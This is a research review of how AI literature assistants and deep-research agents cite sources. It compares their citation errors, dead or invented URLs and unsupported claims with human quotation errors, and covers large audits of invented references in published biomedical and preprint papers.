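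The audit did not cover the strongest agents, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Jeong gave them the hardest questions but scored only the content of their answers, not their citations. They could cite sources that don't support their statements much less often than the audited agents do.

Jeong suggests that a citation to the wrong paper may be more dangerous than an invented citation, because a working link makes readers trust the claim. Jeong did not test this hypothesis, but it deserves attention in health care because, as Peng and Feng point out, many users there lack the time, background knowledge or database access to check a source.

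### How answers depart from their sources

Retrieval can fail to produce a grounded answer for several reasons, which need different remedies. The simplest is that the system never found the right passage. *SpectraQuery* (Vangara, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a battery-science assistant that answers questions using a database of measurements and a collection of 50 documents. The researchers asked it 30 questions, varied the number of passages it received, and had GPT-5 judge whether the measurements and passages supported everything in each answer.

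| Passages supplied | Fully grounded answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83.3% (25 of 30) |
| 10 | 93.3% (28 of 30) |
| 15 | 96.7% (29 of 30) |

Vangara and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to missing passages or mild over-generalisation. In a separate test of the search step, the top five results included only 60% of the papers that experts considered most relevant. The top three passages came from an average of 1.8 different papers, so they often provided less independent evidence than their number suggests.

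The whole improvement is four answers, however, and has two possible explanations. The extra passages may have led the model to write better-supported answers. Or the model may have written much the same answers from memory, and the judge was more likely to find support for them in a longer text. Judging the answers written from 5 passages against all 15 could distinguish between these explanations.

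Adding passages can also make answers worse, because irrelevant ones may distract the model. If a search about naps and memory in people over 65 also returns a study of toddlers, the model may mix the toddlers' results into its answer. The evidence is mixed. SpectraQuery's groundedness kept rising with more passages, up to 15, whereas PaperQA2's accuracy was highest with 5 summaries and its answer precision was highest with 15. Both systems filter or rank their passages first, so neither result shows what a large amount of irrelevant text would do.

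In other cases the system retrieves a relevant document, but the model answers from its training data. Stanford HAI describes an answer from GPT-4 with web search that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less of it. The dose may have come from the model's training data. SourceCheckup does not test whether 360 joules is correct.

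Agents may also skip the documents. On 1,969 OpenBioRQ questions, DeepSeek-V4 used no tools for 31.3% but left only 0.8% unattempted, so it must have answered roughly three in ten from memory. Strong models may lose little by doing this. GPT-5.5 passed 59.6% of the hardest questions with tools and 55.6% without, a difference within the margin of error. To pass, an answer had to earn at least half the marks on a checklist of facts, uncertainties and evidence that a good answer should include. As with ATLAS, a good score therefore does not show that the model used what it retrieved.

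A model can also use the right document but overstate its findings. In Stanford HAI's other example, GPT-4 with web search wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups. The source concluded that "the assumed equal impact of each criterion lacks support in the findings". The relevant passage was available, so better search would not have helped.

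Most overstatement is less blatant. For example, a study might find that naps improved recall in 40 healthy students, and the assistant might write that "napping improves memory". The source partly supports that sentence, which leaves out the group, the size of the study and the kind of memory. Judges often disagree about such cases. Jin and colleagues discuss a claim that four therapies reduce symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, cited to a source that covers only two of them. Their checking model classified this as partial agreement, but the correct label in the test's answer key was neutral. The citation fails under the rule that a source must support the whole statement.

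Sometimes a model produces a claim first and finds a citation for it afterwards. The vaccine answer in OpenBioRQ looks like an example, since the claim and the trial name were right and only the identifier was wrong. Adding citations afterwards can also produce a correct citation by luck. For example, a model might write from its training that older people get less deep sleep, then cite a fetched paper that happens to agree. The citation is correct because the paper supports the sentence, but it is not faithful because the model didn't use the paper to write the sentence. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to confirm the fact, but the model might have written the same sentence and cited the paper even if the paper had reported the opposite.

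SourceCheckup and OpenBioRQ compare finished sentences with sources, so they cannot detect whether a model based its answer on the document it cites. A better test would change the document, for instance by reversing its result, and check whether the answer changes too.

Finally, an answer may match its source even though the source is wrong, out of date or retracted. Human reviewers have the same problem. CRESS, a French research centre for epidemiology and statistics, describes a 2025 study of systematic reviews in leading general medical journals. The study found 50 reviews that had included at least one retracted study. In 74% of cases, the review came out before the retraction, so the reviewers could not have known. A literature assistant that cites one of these reviews today will pass a simple retraction check, because nobody has retracted the review itself. To find the problem, the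 assistant would have to check the studies that the review combined.

The user's question can also lead an assistant to bad sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) raises the concern that if an assistant accepts a false assumption in a question, its search may favour pages that repeat it. The answer could then be fully supported by its sources and still be misleading. The study therefore measures the credibility of the sources as well as whether they support the answer.

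### How often human authors misquote

Unsupported citations are much older than language models. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary".

The best estimate for medicine comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025). Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations (statements that cite a source) and estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way. The rate has not improved since this research began in the 1980s.

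About half of the errors are serious. In 8.0% of quotations, the source did not support the claim at all. For example, one author had cited a source for the claim that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory, but the source did not mention the syndrome. Another 7.8% had minor errors, such as "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also count it as an error to cite a review for a finding that belongs to another paper, which happened in 5.3% of quotations. (These rates come from different sets of studies, so they do not add up to the total.)

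Ten years earlier, Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, had put the total at 25.4%. The rate dropped to 16.9% mostly because the new estimate counts errors per quotation rather than per reference. Authors cite the same reference 1.56 times on average, but some studies reported only the number of references. If a study finds 25 errors in 100 references, the rate is 25% of references but 16% of the roughly 156 quotations. For the new estimate, Baethge and Jergas converted references to quotations where necessary. When they did the same with the 28 studies from the 2015 review, they got 17.0%.

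Error rates also vary widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find a total error rate of anywhere from 5% to 46%. Journals with a higher impact factor had slightly lower rates, but the relationship was weak.

The closest match to Jeong's wrong-paper citations is the 8.0% rate of serious errors in human quotations. Jeong's overall rates of 10.6% and 15.9% are higher, but one of the two judges put DeepSeek-V4 at 7.6%, about the same as human authors. The methods differ considerably, since people judged the human quotations and models judged the agents' citations, mostly from abstracts. The agents were also answering questions that have no settled answer, which may be harder to cite for than the background facts in a typical medical article. The evidence suggests these agents were somewhat worse at citing than published authors, but does not rule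 out that the best agent was equally good.

SourceCheckup's 30% does not belong in the same comparison because it includes statements without any citation. Baethge and Jergas note that none of the studies they reviewed counted missing citations. Nobody knows what share of all the statements in medical articles would fail SourceCheckup's test. Of the published comparisons, the blind test of WikiCrow against Wikipedia treats people and a machine most alike, and WikiCrow had fewer unsupported citations.

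Human authors also make these errors in documents that directly affect patients. Jin and colleagues ran their checking model on recent clinical practice guidelines, which tell doctors how to treat a condition, and found statements that the cited sources did not support. They checked 100 of the flagged cases by hand and confirmed that a significant proportion were errors, many of them about the effects of treatments. A literature assistant that accurately summarises such a guideline will repeat its errors.

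## 2025 to 2026: research agents that search more and cite more

A research agent plans, searches and reads over many steps before it writes a cited report, whereas a basic RAG system searches once and answers from what it finds. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer research agents under the name "deep research". Given the question about naps and memory in people over 65, an agent might search separately for nap length, sleep stages and dementia, find that most of the trials tested students, and search again for trials with older people.

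PaperQA2 and OpenScholar could already search more than once, but research agents do so on a larger scale and often cite much more. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 111 supported citations per report from Google's agent, compared with about 5 from GPT-4o with ordinary web search.

### Where an error can enter

Many research agents combine several language models. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes their usual roles. A planner outlines the report, and searchers condense the pages a search engine returns. Researchers turn this material into notes with citations, and an orchestrator merges the notes into the report. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone because the orchestrator may never see the original pages.

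Each step can add its own kind of error. The planner might drop the condition "over 65". Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, found that agents left between 4% and 28% of a question's requirements unaddressed. A searcher might misread a trial, and a researcher merging two trials might credit one with the other's result. The orchestrator might add a claim from its training. It might also misnumber citations when it combines the notes' separate reference lists. One system that Hirsch and colleagues tested sometimes cited a note's internal label, which means nothing to a reader.

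### Which agent makes the mistakes

Hirsch and colleagues tested the three open-source systems that ranked highest on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026. They ran each system on 20 questions and sampled sentences from every agent's output. They compared each sentence only with the material that agent had received, so errors already in that material did not count against the agent. They counted as mistakes claims that the input did not support, claims based on uncited input, and missing or incomplete citations.

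| Sentences with a mistake | Nvidia AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, summarising one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher, summarising several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter (writes the first draft) | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The systems summarised single pages well but usually struggled to combine several. The comparison between systems is imperfect because AI-Q runs its researcher agents on a small model and its orchestrator on GPT-5.2, while TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout. The judge, GPT-5 mini, matched human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences, so small differences mean little.

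The researchers then traced errors in the final reports to their origin. In AI-Q, 84.7% began with the orchestrator, even though it made fewer errors per sentence than the agents below it. Many of the lower agents' errors probably never reached the report. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation errors. In one case, the orchestrator paraphrased a properly cited note about a Berkshire Hathaway shareholder letter and left out the citation. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a real source that did not contain it.

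Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Citation recall does not measure how misleading a report is, because a true statement with no citation lowers it as much as an invented statistic does.

Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple fixes to AI-Q on 50 questions. Giving the orchestrator original excerpts from the sources instead of the researchers' notes raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1% and citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised precision to 91.0% and recall to 69.6%. The standard errors for recall are 3 to 4 points, so the recall gains could be partly chance. With this instruction, missing citations fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but other citation errors made up a larger share.

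### How one false claim spreads

One AI-Q report shows how a false claim can end up with citations to real articles. A search service's summary stated that the US Space Force had committed to putting tracking data on objects between the Earth and the Moon into shared databases, but none of the pages it summarised contained this. The researcher repeated the claim with the web addresses that came with the summary, and the orchestrator then wrote of "plans" to share the data and cited three real articles. The researcher and the orchestrator had each followed their input, so comparing either one's text with its input would not have exposed the error.

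In another case, a researcher invented commands for a piece of cloud software and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator replaced the commands with a general statement that the software could do the task. This made the false claim vaguer and harder to spot, but it kept the citation.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted errors to measure this effect. They used a chain of four agents that analysed company filings, and altered 346 numbers in the first agent's notes. Suppose the notes give a company's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second agent calculates an 8.3% rise from the false figure, the third explains the rise by supply-chain problems, and the fourth approves the text because it is consistent. Without access to the filings, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the planted errors in the first agent's notes but only 50.9% in the final text.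 Part of this decline may be harmless, because some of the false numbers did not reach the final text.

Singh and Pawar also compared checking the numbers once at the end with checking them after each agent. With the single check, 58.4% of the planted errors survived, compared with 16.2% with the repeated checks. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the final check could only flag errors, while the checks after each agent passed corrections to the next. A final check that sent the report back for revision might have done much better. Still, the first of the repeated checks caught 75.4% of the errors, almost as many as all three together, so checking notes before other agents build on them looks worthwhile.

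Their chain dealt with financial figures, which are easier to verify than most scientific claims. In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that failed on 141 of 346 questions about proteins. For each failure, their software replaced false claims in the agent's working with corrected ones and let the agent continue from there. This produced the right answer in 65 cases (46%). The share was 36% when the agent had started from a wrong fact. The software could try several corrections per question, and a rerun sometimes succeeds by luck, so false claims may have caused fewer than 46% of the failures.

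Across ten models, Feng and colleagues found that the accuracy of the final answers was only weakly related to the severity of false claims in the intermediate steps. A researcher who confirms an agent's conclusion therefore still has reason to check its intermediate findings before reusing them.

Zhan and colleagues checked whether errors spread in the same way in six research agents, five of them commercial. They chose 100 questions that tend to provoke errors, so the error rates are higher than a typical user would see. Between 10% and 15% of claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved, and another 7% to 21% cited the wrong source. Fewer than 2% of the agents' planned steps rested on an earlier false claim. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the work, which is another reason to check early.

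### Dead and invented web addresses

Research agents mostly cite web pages, so an invented reference is often a web address that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested 23,269 addresses from ten systems' answers to the DeepResearch Bench questions. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's addresses did not work.

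Rao and colleagues then looked up the dead addresses in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. If it had a copy, they treated the page as real but gone. Otherwise, they counted the address as invented. By this rule, 3.0% to 13.3% of addresses were invented. They call these rates lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that blocked their software. But some of the rates could be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented.

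The two research agents together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. This is weak evidence about research agents in general, because about 73% of the agents' addresses came from Google's agent. It invented 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the models with ordinary search. The design of the system seems to matter more than the number of steps. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect the agent.

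They also collected 168,021 web addresses from three models' answers to expert questions in 32 fields. In health care and medicine, 17.4% of the addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not work, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. Some of the broken addresses may once have worked, but doctors cannot use them to check an answer.

This problem is fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a small program, urlhealth, that checks whether a web address works and looks for an archived copy. They let models use it while answering 435 questions and replace any address that failed.

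| Addresses that did not work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, usually because a site blocked it or required payment, but most of these worked in a real browser. The models may also have cited less with the tool, since GPT-5.1 gave about 11 addresses per question with it, compared with 46 in the main experiment. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that had already failed.

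### Working links, unsupported claims

A working link can still lead to a page that does not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested 14 models for this problem. The researchers, who work at the consulting firm PwC, gave each model web search and asked it to write cited reports. They took 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and from BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

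A program split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with its citations. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the link worked, whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence, and whether the page supported the sentence's specific facts, such as names, numbers and dates. A model judge decided the second and third checks.

| | Reports with valid citations | Link works | Page relevant | Facts supported |
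|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
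| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |

For the 11 leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were relevant, but those pages supported only 39% to 77% of claims. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page would usually find nothing wrong. The other three models, which are open, often failed to produce a cited report.

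Each model may have answered only 30 questions rather than 130. Every figure in the first column is a multiple of one thirtieth, and some, such as 83.3%, are impossible with 130 questions.

Newer generations have replaced the models in this test, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to current systems. Newer models do not necessarily cite better. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5.

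### How far the design could lower the scores

Mistakes by the judge probably lowered the scores only a little. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments. If it wrongly failed 10% of supported claims and made no other mistakes, GPT-5.4's score of 48% would correspond to a true rate of 53%. For the true rate to be 80%, the judge would have to fail 40% of supported claims, and a review of even 50 judgments should reveal that many mistakes.

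The scoring rule could matter much more. A claim failed if the page contradicted it or lacked the facts, or if the judge was uncertain. A claim should fail when the page lacks the facts, because the citation does not support it. But many citations support only part of a sentence, and a strict judge would fail these too. In Jeong's audit of biomedical agents, treating partial support as failure would cut the share of acceptable citations by more than half with one judge and by about a third with the other.

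The amount of text the judge saw could also have a large effect. For the relevance test, the researchers cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. They do not mention a cut for the test of facts, but if they made the same one, the judge would have missed any evidence further down. The topic of a page is usually clear from its opening, but a particular number may be in a table near the end, so a cut would produce this pattern of high relevance and low support. If a third of the supporting passages came after the cut, a true rate of 72% would appear as 48%.

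Another possible cause is that the program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that had none. Writers often mean a citation to cover several sentences, but some of those sentences may be the model's own reasoning. If 40% of the pairs arose this way and the source supported 30% of them, compared with 80% of the other pairs, the overall support rate would be 60%. The method would lower the rate more for a model that puts its citations at the end of paragraphs than for one that cites every sentence.

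The questions also came from the general web, not from science. Scores on scientific questions could be lower, because papers are long and often behind paywalls, or higher, because abstracts state the main findings. SourceCheckup's results varied widely with the source of the questions, so the difference could be large.

The true rates are therefore probably higher than the published ones, but nobody can say by how much without rescoring the reports. The differences between models are more reliable than the rates themselves, because the same rules applied to every model.

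### Why other tests give higher scores

Du and colleagues reported much higher citation precision in 2025, using some of the same questions. The four research agents they tested scored 90.2% (Perplexity), 83.6% (Grok), 81.4% (Google) and 78.0% (OpenAI). Among models with ordinary search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at 94.0%, but others were weaker, including two that scored 39.4% and 48.7%. The range of 78% to 94% that people sometimes quote leaves out these weaker models.

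In that test, a model judge extracted each statement with the web address cited for it, merged duplicates, and decided whether the page gave enough evidence for the statement. This method is less likely than PwC's program to match a citation to sentences it was not meant to support. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) gives the formula for the score, which is an average over reports, so a report with 5 citations counts as much as one with 100. The systems also differed, since Du and colleagues tested finished products, while Onweller and colleagues gave models their own search set-up.

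A newer result suggests that differences in test method explain much of the gap. GPT-5.2 scored 58.8% in PwC's test, but AI-Q, which uses GPT-5.2 to write its reports, had a citation precision of 87.6% in the study by Hirsch and colleagues. They compared claims with the text the system had retrieved during the run, so paywalls and later changes to a page could not cause failures. They also left out tables and citations to web addresses the system had never retrieved. AI-Q may simply cite better than PwC's agent, but the two scores measure different things. *DRBench Pro* (2026) also warns about comparing benchmarks that use different settings, model versions and definitions.

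A long report can contain many bad citations even when precision is high. Based on figures from Du and colleagues, Google's agent produced roughly 25 unsupported citations per report, OpenAI's about 12 and Perplexity's 3 or 4. Google's agent also produced by far the most supported citations, but readers would have had to check all of the roughly 137 citations in each report to identify them.

A report can also score well on precision even if it has few citations. *DREAM* (2026) uses a measure that penalises claims without a source. Smolagents, an open-source research agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 4.8 out of 100 on it, mainly because it rarely linked claims to particular sources. Its reports still had the best factuality score of the three systems compared.

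*DRACO* (2026) is a broader test that Perplexity built from 100 of its users' requests. Experts wrote an average of 39 criteria for each request. About half the criteria concern factual accuracy and only 12% concern citations, specifically whether the report cites suitable primary documents. A report could therefore score well despite many unsupported sentences, or badly despite a few accurate citations to news articles. Perplexity's agent came first with 70.5%, ahead of Google's at 59.0% and the better of OpenAI's two at 52.1%. Because Perplexity chose the tasks and ran the test itself, others need to confirm the ranking.

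### Does more searching help?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make before writing.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
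| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links worked and pages were relevant at least 92% of the time at every setting. The researchers conclude that the models found suitable pages but had too much information to combine accurately. The average fall, given as 42% in their abstract, is in percentage points.

The number of citations checked at each setting is not reported. The scores for two tool calls could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 (11 of 14) and 5 for Claude Opus 4.6 (4 of 5). With so few citations, the fall in Claude's score could be due to chance, although the fairly steady decline makes this less likely. The fall in GPT-5.4's score is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but more than half of it came between 2 and 10 calls.

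The reports may also have changed. After two searches, a model can write little more than a summary of a few pages, but after 150 it may write a long report full of specific figures, which are harder to support. The test does not separate the effect of more searching from the effect of making more and harder claims. Asking for reports of the same length, on the same points, would help separate them.

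Other studies also suggest that agents make poor use of extra results. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two models answered 100 questions that came with a misleading hint. When each search returned 20 results instead of 5, the right document appeared 8.6 percentage points more often. But the models did not open it more often, and accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error. Zhan and colleagues found that agents used less of what they retrieved late in their work, even when it was more relevant than the earlier material. The agents also tended to ignore information that appeared in only a few places. This is a serious weakness for literature reviews, where the one trial that contradicts the rest may be the most important.

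Citing more does not necessarily improve coverage. *ReportBench* (2025) asked agents to write academic surveys and compared their references with those in surveys by experts. Google's agent made 32 cited statements per report and OpenAI's made 10, yet both found only 3% to 4% of the experts' references. The cited source matched the statement 73% of the time for Google's agent and 79% for OpenAI's.

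More searching and reading does help in some cases. PaperQA3, whose developers gave it more freedom to inspect documents, was more accurate than PaperQA2. On DRACO, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.8% with ordinary search tools and 70.5% inside Perplexity's agent. These results do not contradict PwC's, because they measure the accuracy of the answer or the quality of the report, not whether each source supports the claim it is cited for. An extra search may find the paper that answers a question and also add other sources that the model misreports.

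*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that showing a small model more of each source raised the share of supported citations from 45% to 58%. It did not help the model cite more of the relevant evidence, because the search step had not found it. How much searching helps also depends on the question. In *AutoSearch* (2026), a model answered simple factual questions nearly as well after one search as after several, but it needed more searches for questions that combined several facts.

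An agent also has to recognise when a question has no answer. Zhan and colleagues altered 25 questions to make them unanswerable and ran each one twice. Google's agent correctly rejected none of them, and OpenAI's rejected 7. Salesforce's agent rejected 20 and Qwen's 18, but they did so by declining too readily rather than by judging the evidence better, since neither answered any of another 25 questions that did have answers.

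## 2025 to 2026: invented references in published papers, and the case for calling this a safety problem

Most published error rates come from tests in which nobody corrects the model's output. In practice, a researcher who uses a literature assistant can check its references before publication, and so can co-authors, reviewers and editors. Several groups have now searched published papers to see how many invented references still get through. The results of the two largest audits, both from May 2026, appear to differ by a factor of more than 20.

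### An estimate from 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some were preprints, which authors post online before peer review, from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The rest were a 10% random sample of recent journal articles in PubMed Central (PMC), a free archive of biomedical papers.

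The software first looked up each title in an index combining two large catalogues of papers and found 95.1% of the titles. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33% without a match. Better extraction of the titles reduced this to 1.54%. Finally, the software searched Google Scholar and accepted a title if it found either a clear record or several papers citing the same title. Accepting a title because several papers cite it is lenient, since an invented reference will pass if several authors have copied it from one another.

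Some of the remaining unmatched references are real. They may have appeared in an obscure journal, or the software may have garbled the title. These failures predate ChatGPT, and their rate was fairly stable in all four collections until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the earlier rate as the normal level of error and count only the rise above it. If 0.5% of references had no match in 2022 and 0.8% had none in 2025 (made-up numbers), they would estimate that 0.3% of the 2025 references were invented. The method estimates a rate for a whole collection but cannot identify which unmatched references were invented.

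| | References checked | Invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PMC | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If these trends continued until December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Almost two thirds of the August total comes from PMC, where the number is evidently scaled up from the sample. SSRN has by far the highest rate, 1.91%, but the least data, with 767 invented references out of only about 40,000.

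The estimate assumes that only language models raised the unmatched rate after 2022, which may not be quite true. For example, databases take time to add new works, so a paper from 2025 may cite more real works that are still missing from them, though the Google Scholar search should find many of these. The estimate could also be too low, because Zhao and colleagues compared only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors does not count as invented. They consider their figures a lower bound. They also found more invented references in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with more such signs. This makes it likely that language models caused most of the rise.

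### Who cites invented references, and who gets the credit

The typical affected paper has a few invented references among many real ones. In PMC, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.018 points. SSRN had more of the badly affected papers, with a rise of 2 points, but the lightly affected group still grew much more. These data do not fit the idea that a few careless authors account for most of the invented references.

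Small teams and less experienced authors cite invented references more often. Zhao and colleagues counted how many papers each paper's last author, in many fields the senior researcher, had published by 2022. For papers with invented references, the number was 62% lower than for comparable papers on arXiv, 73% lower on SSRN and 27% lower in PMC. By 2025 these authors had largely caught up in output, which Zhao and colleagues think is consistent with language models helping newcomers write more. But people with few earlier papers have more room to grow than established researchers, so some of this catching up would probably have happened anyway.

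Many invented references name real researchers as authors. When Zhao and colleagues matched the names on invented references in arXiv papers to researchers' profiles, the researchers they found had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those in comparable real references. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names. An invented citation probably does little for anyone's career. But the real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors, and this matters more because real references far outnumber invented ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models recommended many of these real references too. The comparison does not rule out another explanation, which is that inexperienced authors may cite famous names without a model's help.

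Screening catches only some invented references. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected were invented, several times the rate in those they accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of invented references still got through moderation. Journal reviewing and editing also seldom remove them. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PMC, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This comparison doesn't measure how often journals reject papers with invented references, because a preprint that every journal rejected has no published version.

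Readers can take only limited reassurance from a journal's standing. Invented references were clearly rarer in the top tenth of journals by impact and clearly more common in the bottom tenth. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

### The Lancet letter

*The Lancet* published the other large audit as a letter from Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. They examined 2.5 million papers from PMC's Open Access collection, published between January 2023 and February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The software used a reference's identifier to fetch the official record, then compared that record with the reference. If they didn't match, it applied several filters to remove false alarms and searched four databases for the cited work. If none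 of them had it, the software counted the reference as fabricated. If one did, the work was real and only the identifier was wrong.

Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 were fabricated. They appeared in 2,810 papers.

| | Invented references per 10,000 papers | Papers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 51.3 (last quarter) | 1 in 458 (whole year) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 56.9 | 1 in 277 |

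About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, but in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked did not exist. All 18 suited the paper's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors. Review articles were 57% more likely to be affected than other papers. Topaz and colleagues also saw signs of paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts. Two people were the core co-authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal in a single year. Those papers contained 15 invented references on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria.

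In both audits, the steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024, well after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues suggest the lag reflects the 100 to 200 days that journals usually take to publish a paper. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the rise began at about the same time on preprint servers, where there is little delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest the cause was web search, which models had gained by then and could use to produce citations. Search usually makes invented references rarer, but it may also have led many more people to ask models for references. Neither group tested its explanation.

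### Why the two audits seem to disagree

Counted per paper, Zhao and colleagues' estimate is about 24 times as high as the *Lancet* letter's. The two figures can't be compared directly, because 0.27% is 27 per 10,000 *references* and the letter's rate is 56.9 per 10,000 *papers*. The PMC papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled have about 51 references each, so 10,000 of them have about 510,000 references, and 0.27% of those is nearly 1,400.

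Counting affected papers narrows the gap but does not close it. Zhao and colleagues report that the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. Even the smallest increase is equivalent to 200 in every 10,000 papers, while 1 in 277 is equivalent to about 36.

The main reason for the gap between the two audits is probably that Topaz and colleagues left out references without a PubMed identifier, a limitation noted in Practical Neurology. They checked 97.1 million of 126 million references, or about 39 per paper. Their rate for early 2026 is therefore about 0.015% of the references they checked, which reduces the gap from 24-fold to 18-fold. The 29 million references they left out may include many invented ones, because publishing software often adds identifiers by looking up each reference, and it will usually find nothing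 for a work that does not exist. If slightly more than 1% of the excluded references were invented, the two audits would agree.

In an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz said that avoiding false alarms was the hardest technical problem, because even a tiny error rate produces many of them when there are so many references. Human reviewers checked the system's results and put its precision at 91%, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged are real. The researchers did not estimate how many invented references the system missed, but it probably missed many, because it accepts a case only after several filters.

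How researchers count references that software cannot check can substantially change the hallucination rate they report. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five models answering questions about orthodontics, the rate rose from 74.2% to 89.8% when the researchers counted citations as missing if the database request had failed.

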